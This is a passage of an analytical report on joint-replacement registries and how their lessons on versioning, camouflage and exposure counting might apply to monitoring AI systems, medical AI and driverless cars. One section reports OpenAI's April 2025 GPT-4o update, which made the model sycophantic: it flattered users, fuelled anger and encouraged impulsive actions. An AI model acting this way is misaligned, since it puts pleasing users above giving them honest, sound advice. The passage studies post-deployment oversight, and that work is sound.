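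The best test of RSA so far is *The long-term revision risk of RSA-tested and non-RSA-tested TKA implants* (Van der Lelij, Pijls and colleagues, 2026), which compared 83,638 Dutch knee replacements that used an RSA-tested implant with 104,105 that did not. An implant counted as tested only from the date its RSA study appeared, since surgeons could not have acted on the results before then. After five years, surgeons had revised 2.2% of the knees with tested implants and 2.5% of the others. Surprisingly, the tested group had the higher revision rate after ten years, at 3.6% against 3.3%. Loosening, which RSA is supposed to predict, was also more common in the tested group, at 1.8% against 1.4%. Matching the exact implant variant did not change this pattern.

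This does not refute RSA, because an implant could be tested without passing. The worst of the main tested implants was the cemented Optetrak, with 9.1% revised at ten years. Its RSA study came out in 2004, eight years before researchers proposed limits for acceptable movement, and by those limits the implant would have counted as at risk. The inserts in that study may also have been packaged in better bags than later ones. The Dutch result does show that surgeons should not treat having an RSA study as a mark of quality, and that a test on an early version can stop being valid when the manufacturer makes a seemingly minor change.

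Questionnaires about pain and movement can pick up problems in patients who have not had a revision. Hospitals can send them out a year after surgery, well before most revisions. The main difficulty is getting people to answer. In the Dutch registry, only 30% of patients with a first hip replacement had health scores from both before the operation and a year after it, and for revised knees the figure was 6.7%. The results will be misleading if unhappy patients are more or less likely to reply than others. Questionnaires also cannot replace RSA. Van der Lelij and colleagues report that early movement of a knee implant is unrelated to changes in patients' scores, so an implant can be working loose while the patient is still satisfied.

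### Do registries reduce revisions?

Okafor and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the Australian registry's benefits were worth 10.29 times its cost. The registry cost AU$42 million to run between 1999 and 2022, after discounting. The researchers valued the benefits at AU$280 million for avoided revisions, AU$130 million for the better health of the patients who avoided them, and AU$24 million for recalls. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the registry.

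Nobody has observed an Australia without a registry, so the evaluation had to simulate one. It also assumed that:

- the registry deserves the credit for 20% of recalls;
- patients' health scores had been the same since 1999, although the registry began collecting them only in 2017;
- a patient who needs a revision spends six months in poor health first.

The recall assumption matters little because recalls make up only about 5% of the benefit. The estimated benefit depends almost entirely on how many revisions the registry prevented, a figure taken from an earlier statistical study.

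*Are joint replacement registries associated with burden of revision changes?* (Okafor, Nghiem and Byrnes, 2023) compared countries with and without registries, before and after the registries began, and allowed for a general trend over time. It measured the "revision burden", the share of all joint replacements in a year that are revisions. Registries were associated with a revision burden 3.8 percentage points lower for hips and 1.6 points lower for knees, reductions of about 19% and 22%.

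The comparison is based on little data. Only two countries without a registry, Iceland and Taiwan, supplied hip figures, and Iceland's stopped in 1996. Registries began in different years, so the researchers had to choose a date to divide "before" from "after" in countries that never had a registry. Moving that date from 1994 to 2012 halved the estimated effect for hips, from 4.7 points to 2.35.

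Revision burden is a crude measure. Suppose surgeons in a country do 1,000 revisions and 9,000 first operations a year, which gives a burden of 10%. If first operations rise to 14,000 and revisions stay the same, the burden falls to 6.7% although no implant has improved. Revisions come years after first operations, so any country where joint replacement is growing quickly will look better for a while. If surgery grew faster in countries with registries, comparing burdens between countries would overstate the benefit of having a registry.

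The 2025 evaluation found that the registry was worth its cost with every set of inputs it tested. Those tests allowed for imprecision in the earlier estimate, but not for the possibility that something other than registries caused the difference. The ratio of ten is therefore doubtful. The conclusion that the registry pays for itself is much safer, because it would hold even if the registry produced only a tenth of the estimated benefit.

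*Assessing the value for money of a registry* (van Veghel, Hannink and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many revisions the Dutch registry would have to prevent to cover its cost. The registry, which funded the study, receives €20 per operation from insurers, or about €10 million from 2014 to 2022. It would need to prevent 119 to 145 hip revisions and 106 to 134 knee revisions over 30 years, which is one or two of each per hospital. A single good warning could prevent that many. Pijls cites ten-year revision rates of 15.5% for large-headed metal-on-metal hips with a stem and 5.1% for conventional hips. At those rates, giving about 1,400 patients the conventional hip instead would avoid about 145 revisions.

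Whether Dutch revision rates have fallen depends on the measure. According to Pijls, the five-year rate fell from 2.7% for hips implanted in 2009 and 2010 to 2.2% for those implanted in 2017 and 2018. For partial knees it fell from 9.7% to 3.9%. But Van Veghel and colleagues found that the one-year rate for hips was lowest in 2014, at 1.56%, rose to 2.12% in 2017 and was 1.77% in 2022. Some of the early rise may reflect better reporting, since the registry was still missing about a tenth of knee revisions in 2012. Surgical methods, implants and patients also changed over these years, so we can't tell from either series what the registry achieved.

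A randomised trial within the Dutch registry gives better evidence of cause and effect. Ten hospitals received monthly feedback on their results, training in how to read it, and suggested improvements, while others carried on as usual. Van Veghel and colleagues report that patients at the ten hospitals had 1.24 times the odds of a good outcome (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.48), defined as no revision within a year, no readmission or complication within 30 days, and no prolonged hospital stay. The trial shows that registry data can improve care when hospitals get help in using them. It did not test whether naming a bad implant protects patients, and shorter hospital stays could account for much of the benefit.

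## When a changed product counts as a new one

A registry can calculate a revision rate correctly and still miss a failing implant if it counts that implant together with sound ones of the same name. This happened in Britain with the NexGen, a family of knee implants from the American company Zimmer Biomet. Developers of AI systems also change their products without renaming them, much more often than implant makers do. Anyone setting up a registry of AI systems would have to decide which changes make a new product.

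### The NexGen knee

In 2012 Zimmer Biomet began marketing a modified tibial tray, the metal plate that covers the top of the shinbone. According to the BBC's *Knee implant used by NHS known for years to be faulty*, the tray lacked a layer of plastic that earlier, well-regarded versions had. It was also cheaper, and hospitals had no particular reason to expect problems. Over the next decade, surgeons implanted it in more than 10,000 patients.

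In 2014 a surgeon asked the National Joint Registry to investigate "high flex" NexGen knees. Smyth (2025) explains in *Knee Replacements*, a health minister's written answer to parliament, that the data did not reach the registry's outlier threshold. The registry told the MHRA anyway, because the knees seemed to fail in one particular way, with the tray working loose from the shinbone. The MHRA discussed this with the manufacturer and closed the matter. The registry reported the knees again in 2021, when it had more data and the signal was stronger.

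Surgeons noticed the failures in the meantime. Eric Masterson, a knee surgeon in Limerick, started using NexGen implants in 2012 and then had to revise far more knees than before. People began to question his competence. When he raised the problem, company representatives said it was not widespread. He also asked to compare notes with British surgeons, but internal documents seen by the BBC show that the company would approach only those "happy with their NexGen patients". Their experience could not have shown whether the knee was failing. Zimmer Biomet told the BBC that it acts appropriately when new data become available.

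In 2014 the tray had been on sale for only about two years, so closing the matter was defensible given the data then available. The seven-year gap before the next report is harder to justify, since the registry gained data every month. One patient received the implant as late as 2021. It slipped and began to wear away her shinbone, leaving her barely able to move.

Zimmer Biomet recalled unused trays from the British market in 2022. The MHRA's *NexGen Knee replacement* (2023) gives the registry's evidence, which concerns the tray in combination with either of two femoral components, the parts that cap the end of the thighbone:

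| Femoral component | Knees | All revisions, as a multiple of the expected number (95% interval) | Revisions for a loose tray, as a multiple of the expected number (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPS Flex | 6,859 | 2.04 (1.83 to 2.26) | 5.41 (4.64 to 6.28) |
| LPS Flex GSF | 3,571 | 1.85 (1.58 to 2.16) | 4.49 (3.55 to 5.62) |

Analysts compared the two groups with the registry's 1,193,124 other total knee replacements. They calculated the expected number of revisions from the rate among those other replacements, adjusting for sex, age group and year of operation. The widths of the intervals imply roughly 500 revisions in the two groups together, about 250 more than expected.

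Loosening could account for the whole excess. If a loose tray normally causes 24% of knee revisions, and these knees had every other problem at the usual rate, their overall ratios would be 2.06 and 1.84, almost exactly the values in the table.

Within 48 hours of the safety notice in December 2022, the British registry gave 102 hospitals lists of their affected patients, covering 9,125 people who were still alive and had not had a revision. Tracing the 3M Capital patients had taken years. The registry had recorded exactly who received the NexGen combinations, but for years nobody had shown that those combinations were failing.

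### Why the brand average looked normal

About 183,000 people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland had received a NexGen knee by 2022, according to Patient Safety Learning (2022), which summarised a report in The Telegraph. The brand came in 88 possible variants. The two failing combinations add up to 10,430 knees, or 5.7% of the total. If they failed at twice the usual rate and all the others were average, the rate for the whole brand would be

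0.057 × 2 + 0.943 × 1 = 1.057

times the usual one. The brand would look about 6% worse than average, whereas the registry reports an implant to the regulator at twice the rate of its group. To push the whole brand over that threshold, the two combinations would have had to fail at more than 18 times the usual rate.

Good variants make the problem worse. The National Joint Registry's *19th Annual Report* (2022) notes that some other NexGen variants did better than expected. If the failure rate of all the others had been 10% below average, the brand's rate would have been 0.96 times the average, and a surgeon checking the brand would have found it slightly better than its rivals.

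Counting only revisions for a loose tray would have shown a much larger increase than 6%. The two combinations together had about five times the expected number of these revisions, enough to raise the brand's rate for them by about 23%, which is still far below any outlier threshold.

Surgeons call this effect camouflage. *Implant brand portfolios, the potential for camouflage of data* (2021) shows how quickly variants multiply. A simple knee brand might offer two shapes, one that keeps a ligament at the back of the knee and one that replaces it, each with or without a new surface for the kneecap, which makes four combinations. With two options for each component there are 32, and a brand that also offers cemented and uncemented versions can easily reach 192. Registries did not review revision rates in that much detail at the time.

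The British registry now compares a variant with the average for all knees if surgeons report concerns about it or if an implant seems to fail in a very specific way. It reports the variant to the manufacturer and the regulator if the probability of so large a difference arising by chance is below 0.001. This strict limit is sensible when a brand has many variants. If the registry tested 88 sound variants, a limit of 0.05 would produce four or five false alarms in each round of tests, while a limit of 0.001 would produce one in about every eleven rounds.

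This separate test mattered because the registry's main rule might have missed the two NexGen combinations even if they had been assessed on their own. Neither combination's interval for overall revisions lies wholly above 2.

Since 2020 the registry has routinely analysed knee brands separately according to whether the kneecap was resurfaced, and since 2021 also by how far the design restricts the knee's movement. But finer analysis still depends on someone becoming suspicious. In *Camouflage uncovered*, Wilton, Skinner and Haddad (2023) called for more elaborate methods that would find such variants routinely, but the National Joint Registry (2024) still described the same triggers a year later. The British Orthopaedic Association (2025) also supports setting up a group to investigate failed implants, partly by examining those that surgeons remove.

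The missing plastic does not by itself explain why the tray came loose. The Australian regulator, the TGA, lists seven other femoral components with which the same tray has no raised revision rate. The failing product was therefore a combination of tray and femoral component, and that combination had no catalogue number of its own. The TGA's notice gives a device identifier for each of the tray's six sizes. A hospital can use these to find the trays on its shelves, but not to tell which patients have the failing combination. The registry could identify those patients because it records every component in each knee.

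Grouping the two versions of the ASR hip by their shared cup, by contrast, might have exposed the fault sooner. No single definition of the product would have worked for both implants, but a record of the parts lets analysts regroup the data when they suspect a particular fault.

### What can change in an AI system

Changing an AI system's model, instructions, tools or settings creates a new version, but drift can affect a version even if nobody has changed it.

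| Change | Example | Who would know | New version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model under an old name | A developer retrains its chat assistant | The developer | Yes |
| New instructions or tools | A clinic connects an assistant to its own treatment guidelines | Whoever made the change | Yes |
| New local settings | A hospital raises the risk score at which an alarm sounds | The hospital | Yes, at that hospital |
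| New circumstances (drift) | A hospital starts to receive a different kind of patient | Possibly nobody | No |

The name on the screen may stay the same through every change to an AI system, so an incident report that gives only that name would be about as informative as a revision record that gives only the brand name "NexGen".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI introduced the model GPT-4o in its assistant ChatGPT in May 2024. Within a year it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, the company trains the model further, making it more likely to produce answers that rate highly on several measures called reward signals. Staff test many small adjustments separately and then combine them.

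The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (trying to please the user at the expense of good advice). The updated model flattered people, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. As with the NexGen tray, the fault seems to have come from combining parts that had looked sound separately.

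The model did well in automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company went ahead with the release and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, people using "GPT-4o" had used the previous model, the updated model, the updated model with new instructions, and the previous model again. During each rollout, some people had the old version while others had the new one.

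OpenAI reports that the new instructions removed much of the harm before it restored the old model. If so, a registry that recorded only the model would miss a change that users could notice, so it should treat the instructions as part of the version.

A yearly average under the name GPT-4o would have hidden the episode. The update was in use for about four days, so if it had doubled the rate of some harm, the average rate would have risen by about 13% for April and about 1% for the year. Daily figures would have shown the increase clearly, because nearly all users switched versions within two days. Such an increase is harder to detect with implants, because surgeons may use an old tray and a new one side by side for years.

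But an outsider who saw complaints jump would also need to know that the model had changed. OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. A news event or an influx of new users might have seemed an equally good explanation. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI found the problem within days, far faster than any joint registry could have. But sycophancy is visible in a single conversation, and other harms may take longer to appear. For example, an assistant might gradually make some people too dependent on it for emotional support, and a typical user might have gone through four or five versions before anyone noticed. A hip patient keeps one implant until a surgeon revises it, so analysts can link the failure to a design. To link a slow harm to one version of an AI, they would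 have to compare people who had spent more time with that version to people who had spent less. If everyone changes version on the same day, analysts may find few such differences.

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations. It concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch", and the Capital hip's investigators concluded much the same about implant design. Both statements go too far, because companies and investigators write reports about the small changes that went wrong, and most NexGen variants did no worse than other knees. The two cases show that a developer can't reliably tell beforehand which small changes will matter.

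### Local settings and drift

Hospitals can also alter how a system performs without changing the model. Suppose a program gives each patient a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 50 of every 1,000 patients develop it. For every 1,000 patients, one hospital sets the alarm at a low score, catches 45 of the 50 cases and has 300 false alarms. Another sets it higher, catches 35 and has 60 false alarms. The same model misses 10% of cases in the first hospital and 30% in the second. The lower setting may still be the worse choice if it produces so many false alarms that nurses begin to ignore every alarm.

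*Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) describes how much depends on where a program is used. A well-staffed teaching hospital can follow up the program's recommendations when a small rural one cannot. Price also cites an analysis of AI device problems reported to the FDA. Most were technical, but those that involved how people used the device were four times as likely to have harmed a patient. Part of that difference may arise because people report problems of use mainly when someone gets hurt. Even so, a registry that recorded the software but not how each hospital used it would miss an important source of harm.

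Drift is harder to notice because nobody has changed the system. When the coronavirus pandemic began in 2020, programs that predicted sepsis became much less accurate because hospital patients were suddenly very different from those of a few months before. Smaller changes can also cause drift, such as new scanners, new treatments, and doctors changing their habits in response to the program. According to Price, the technical performance of an unchanged system typically gets worse over time.

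A hospital can often tell drift from a change in the system by rerunning a fixed set of old cases. If the results on the old cases are the same as before but those on current patients are worse, the circumstances have probably changed. If the results on the old cases have changed too, the system has changed. Language models can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed, so the hospital would have to compare error rates over many cases instead of single answers.

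A system should keep its version number when drift makes it less accurate. If the number changes, analysts may not see that the system is the same, and may look for a fault in the software that isn't there. The record must include the date and place of use along with the version, just as a joint registry records the hospital as well as the implant.

### Planned changes to medical AI

In the United States, medical AI has some of the most detailed rules on when a changed product needs a new review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a company generally has to make a further submission to the FDA to change a device already on the market. This is a heavy burden for software that a developer could improve every few months. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting companies describe their changes in advance, and Congress authorised this in 2022.

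The document in which a company does so is called a predetermined change control plan. Under the guidance now in force, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it should contain:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their likely effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

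Price gives the example of a program that helps doctors assess skin lesions from photographs. A plan could allow the company to add new smartphone cameras that met stated specifications and passed the planned tests, but not to sell the program directly to patients, because that would be a new intended use. The plans also do not yet cover a system that keeps adjusting itself. By early 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices, none of which could change its own parameters automatically.

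Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that most manufacturers of the AI-enabled devices they examined were not using such a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.

Without a plan, a company usually uses the FDA's 510(k) route to show that the new version is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. But even if version B is substantially equivalent to version A, and C to B, C may still differ a good deal from A.

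Suppose a program detects 92% of tumours, and reviewers accept any update whose detection rate is at most one percentage point below the previous version's. After ten accepted updates, the program could detect only 82%. If reviewers instead compared each update with the original, they would reject a second one-point drop, because the program would then be two points below the original.

Price describes an extreme case of such a chain, in which a program that looked for abnormal breast tissue in MRI scans served as the point of comparison for one that looked for abnormal brain tissue in X-ray scans. Joint implants have had the same problem. The Capital hip reached patients as a near copy of the Charnley, and a later hip could have reached them as a near copy of the Capital.

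A change control plan offers some protection, because planned changes must keep the device equivalent to the one it was compared with at its first authorisation, so the company can't use each planned update as the starting point for the next. But comparing every version with an old reference has a drawback, because the original test cases may come from scanners that hospitals no longer use. Testing each new version on both old and recent cases would show whether it had become worse at the original task or merely better suited to current equipment.

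A plan helps a registry by listing the changes to expect, but an analyst also has to know which version each hospital was running on a given day. The FDA has partly addressed this. It added a section on version control to its guidance in December 2024, according to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that companies using a plan also have labelling obligations.

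### Version identifiers and logs

Existing public databases are poorly suited to tracking AI versions. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, examined 20 regulators' databases of medical devices. Most did not mark which devices contained AI. The same product could have different names in different countries, and Britain's public register did not disclose device names at all. Approvals, incident reports and recalls were typically in separate databases with different search terms. The researchers also warn that frequent updates can make a system differ from the version originally tested, without the same level of oversight. They call for regulators to connect their databases and follow devices throughout their use.

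Connected databases would help only if they identified the version as well as the product. An identifier could work like the component labels on a joint registry's form, with separate entries for:

- the exact model;
- the standing instructions;
- the tools and document collections available to the model;
- the local settings;
- the times at which this version started and stopped running at each site.

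A company that does not want to publish its instructions could instead publish a fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the text and that changes if anyone alters a single character. Two hospitals could then compare fingerprints to check whether they were using the same instructions, without seeing the text. Correcting a spelling mistake changes the fingerprint as completely as removing a safety rule does, so it would not show how much two texts differed. An analyst would still need a plain description of the change.

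A developer can record most of this automatically, but deciding where a version ends is harder. Price points out that a language model is in one sense very stable, because training a leading one takes months and costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. But its answers can change within one conversation. For example, a user might upload several labelled medical images and tell the model to treat them as the correct standard, and the model would take them into account from then on.

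It is more practical to define a version by what the developer or hospital sets before the user starts than by everything that affects an answer, which would give every conversation its own version. What the user adds then belongs to the circumstances of use, like a patient's age or weight in a joint registry. Memory is hard to classify because the developer decides how it works but the content comes from the user. It still belongs in the record, since OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. A log could at least note whether memory was switched on.

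### Splitting versions too finely

Detailed records create the opposite danger to camouflage, because dividing a brand into its combinations can leave too few cases of each to reveal a bad one. If surgeons implanted 5,000 knees of a brand with 192 combinations, in equal numbers, each combination would be used about 26 times. After five years, each would have about 130 component years and, at 0.5 revisions per 100 component years, fewer than one expected revision. A combination that failed at three times that rate would have about two, which could easily be chance.

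AI versions can multiply faster. Five updates of a model, ten sets of instructions and four sets of tools make 200 possible versions, and if 50 hospitals each choose their own settings, there are 10,000. A million uses, spread evenly, would give each version 100. If a serious error occurs once in 10,000 uses, there will be about 100 errors across all versions. Nearly every version will have none and look perfect, while a version with a single error will seem to fail in 1% of uses, a hundred times the true rate. Rarer failures require more uses to judge a version, but dividing the data this far would leave too little per version for almost any analysis.

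The remedy is to record each version separately and combine versions for analysis. An analyst might start with all versions of one model, then separate them by instructions or by hospital if there is reason to suspect a problem. The British registry treats knee brands this way, and both approaches have the same weakness, which is that someone has to suspect a problem first. Testing can't determine which versions are safe to combine either. For example, the sycophantic update had looked like an improvement on OpenAI's tests.

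Bayesian methods can also help, by combining a small group's data with information from a larger group. Suppose that a brand usually has 0.5 revisions per 100 component years, and analysts give this history the weight of 400 component years, which would contain two revisions. A new variant has had three revisions in 100 component years, a rate of 3.0. The combined estimate is (3 + 2) / (100 + 400), or 1.0 per 100. The variant's own record counts for more as it grows. If the variant reaches 30 revisions in 1,000 component years, the same rate as before, the estimate rises to (30 + 2) / (1,000 + 400), or 2.3 per 100.

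Borrowing keeps a few chance early failures from making a sound variant look bad, but it also makes a bad variant look better for a while, which is a milder form of camouflage. The estimate depends heavily on which products the analyst borrows from. Early estimates for the ASR XL would have looked reassuring if they borrowed from other conventional hips, and worrying if they borrowed from the resurfacing version with the same cup. AI products can also share parts, since many companies build differently named tools on one developer's model. If a fault in that model shows up in a tool for drafting clinic letters, an analyst should also check the other tools that use the model, even if each has too few reports to raise an alarm.

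## Counting the use of AI systems

To calculate how often each version of an AI system fails, a registry needs a count of its uses, including those that went well. Even a complete record of which version was running at every site on every day would not be enough. For most AI systems, outsiders have no such count and must rely on collections of incidents. Driverless cars come closest to having a true failure rate, because one company publishes its mileage.

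### AI incident databases

The best-known collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, a public website that the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains from people's submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news headlines about AI from around the world. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that entries in such databases are typically news events and can concern any AI system. In one entry, police in New Orleans had used banned facial-recognition software, and the harm came from the decision to use it rather than from any particular error by the software.

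A count of these entries mainly shows what journalists wrote about. If the count doubles in a year, AI systems may have become more dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have taken more interest.

Researchers can still use the entries to study other questions. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that organisations had monitored the systems that failed. They started with 1,365 records and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. A program then searched the reports for evidence about nine duties, taken from the European Union's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary American framework. In 77.1% of the incidents, it found no evidence of the post-market monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Journalists, users, regulators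 and other outsiders discovered 95% of the incidents.

The 77.1% is not a rate of law-breaking, and Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from proven violations. Many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and a company may monitor its system without any journalist mentioning it.

They put more weight on the finding that, of the 24 incidents organisations found themselves, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. But the program used how an incident came to light as part of its evidence of monitoring, so some of this gap follows from the definition. The database also probably misses many failures that companies find and fix before anyone outside notices, so the 95% can't be used to work out what share of all failures companies catch.

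### Reports about medical AI

MAUDE, the American database that held the reports on the Attune knee, has a firmer basis than news coverage because manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if they recurred. But according to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, only 215 of the 5.1 million reports MAUDE received from 2015 to 2019 were about products classed as medical software.

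*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. It states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Its table, which sorts the reports by product code, a label that similar devices share, suggests a lower figure, since the four largest codes account for 776 reports, or 82%. Either way, a few products account for most of the reports. A system that identifies microbes has 319, and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app has 275.

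None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Across all medical devices, 22% of reports lacked the date and 13% lacked the occupation. The categories can be misleading. Two reports were classed as deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter, but neither family had linked the death to the meter. Another report recorded an injury after a heart scan analysis wrongly came back negative, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst.

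Even complete reports would not give a failure rate, because MAUDE does not record how often people use each device. The glucose meter may have 275 reports because it is unreliable, because it is popular or because its manufacturer is unusually diligent about reporting. Babic and colleagues conclude that nobody can compare the safety of two products without knowing how much each is used. A low number of reports is no more informative than a high one. One remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right staff.

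*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers AI devices cleared up to July 2023, found adverse event reports for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%. More devices had been recalled than had any report, so the absence of reports is poor evidence of safety. Researchers also have trouble finding the reports that exist. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, they had to search MAUDE by manufacturer and device names, which do not identify the version.

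### Working with shares instead of totals

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a more useful way to collect reports, in which a scheme would cover one AI system, accept reports from anyone the system affects, combine them as they arrive and trigger some action when a pattern emerges. They know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI. They suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter served this purpose informally for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI could see that many people had the same complaint. Complaints about a fault that affects few people, or that makes a dull post, would not spread in the same way.

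Such a scheme still has no count of the uses that went well. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) work without one by comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of all the people exposed to the system. Suppose a bank uses a program to decide on loans, and one group makes up 20% of applicants but 35% of the people who complain of unfair refusals. That group is over-represented among the complainants by a factor of 35/20, or 1.75.

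Some of that excess may arise because people in the group complain more readily. The group's true risk, relative to the average applicant's, is

(share of reports ÷ share of applicants) ÷ (the group's reports per harm ÷ the average reports per harm).

If the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75/1.25). The analyst doesn't need to know the total number of applicants or harms. In tests on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method identified groups that researchers already knew were worse affected, using only a fraction of the original data.

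The result depends heavily on the assumption about reporting, which cannot be checked from the reports alone. If the group might complain twice as readily as average, the lower limit falls to 1.75/2, or 0.875, and there is no longer evidence of extra harm.

The method can suggest who is worse off, but estimating how often harm occurs takes even stronger assumptions. Dai and colleagues give the example of a group over-represented in the reports by a factor of 1.5. If harmed members report at twice the population's average rate and unharmed members at the average rate, then half the group has been harmed. But if only one person in 1,000 files a report on average, half of the harmed members do so, and unharmed members never do, then the same factor means that 0.3% of the group has been harmed.

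A registry could apply the same idea to versions. If a new version handled 20% of conversations but drew 35% of complaints, it would deserve a closer look. The developer would have to disclose only these shares, not the totals, which it may prefer to keep secret. This works only while several versions are in use. Once everyone has moved to the new version, it accounts for all conversations and complaints, so the ratio of its complaint share to its conversation share is 1 however badly it behaves.

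### Choosing a unit of exposure

Registries measure implant exposure in component years. AI systems have no single natural equivalent, and the appropriate unit depends on the kind of harm.

| Unit | What counts as one | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One request and its answer | Errors contained in a single answer |
| Conversation | All the exchanges in one session | Failures that build up over several answers |
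| User | One person over a stated period | Slow harms, such as dependence on an assistant |
| Decision | One output that settles a case | Loans, benefits, job applications |
| Patient | One person during one course of care | Tools that assess the same person repeatedly |
| Mile | One mile driven | Vehicles |

The choice can change which system looks safer. Here are invented figures for two assistants over one month:

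| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Users | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Harmful answers | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful answers per million queries | 20 | 50 |
| Harmful answers per million conversations | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful answers per 1,000 users | 2 | 4 |

Assistant A looks more than twice as safe as Assistant B per query, half as safe per conversation and twice as safe per user. All three comparisons are correct. They differ because A's conversations are five times as long as B's, and B's users come back four times as often as A's.

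A clinic choosing between the assistants would need to know why A's conversations are longer. If A takes ten exchanges to draft a letter that B drafts in two, the clinic should compare rates per conversation, because each conversation produces one letter. If people get more done in a conversation with A, the rate per query is fairer. A health department that wants to know how many people an assistant harms would start by counting users, but would also need to know whether the 200 harmful answers went to 200 people or to 20.

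Medical tools raise the same problem. A program that scores a patient every hour produces 240 scores in ten days, while one that scores once a day produces ten. If both miss the same patients, the hourly program has 1/24 as many missed patients per score. A developer who could choose the unit after seeing the results would prefer the most flattering one, so a registry should set the unit before anyone sees them.

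### Crash rates for driverless cars

The use of driverless cars can be measured in miles, a fairly natural unit, and a crash is harder to overlook than a bad answer. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order. The order covers cars that drive themselves and cars with driver assistance that a human must supervise. NHTSA amended it in April 2025, and the current version took effect that June, according to the Department of Transportation.

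A company must now report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an air bag. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists these among the conditions. The requirement applies only to companies that NHTSA has named in the order and served with it. Truck Driver News' *Automated Vehicles Face New Crash Reporting Review* reports that the agency has asked for approval to collect the data for three more years.

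The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, complains that the data are of limited use because they are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential. The carmakers' objection is a good reason to collect mileage as well as crashes, so the two positions are compatible. NHTSA plans a rule that would identify measures for tracking the safety of automated driving, according to a notice from the Office of Management and Budget.

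Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, voluntarily publishes its mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, used this mileage to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the work this took. Companies had reported minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police, so the raw counts were not comparable. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, and then incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while the automation was off.

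That left 736 crashes. For *Rise of the machines*, researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an air bag had gone off, but not if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. Only 22% qualified: 89 crashes involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell whether it was safer than Waymo or far more dangerous.

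Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the resulting rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be between roughly 60% and 76%. The researchers' judgements add some uncertainty, but a few misjudged cases would not change the conclusion, because Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate. People also fail to report about half of all crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

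Waymo publishes more recent figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

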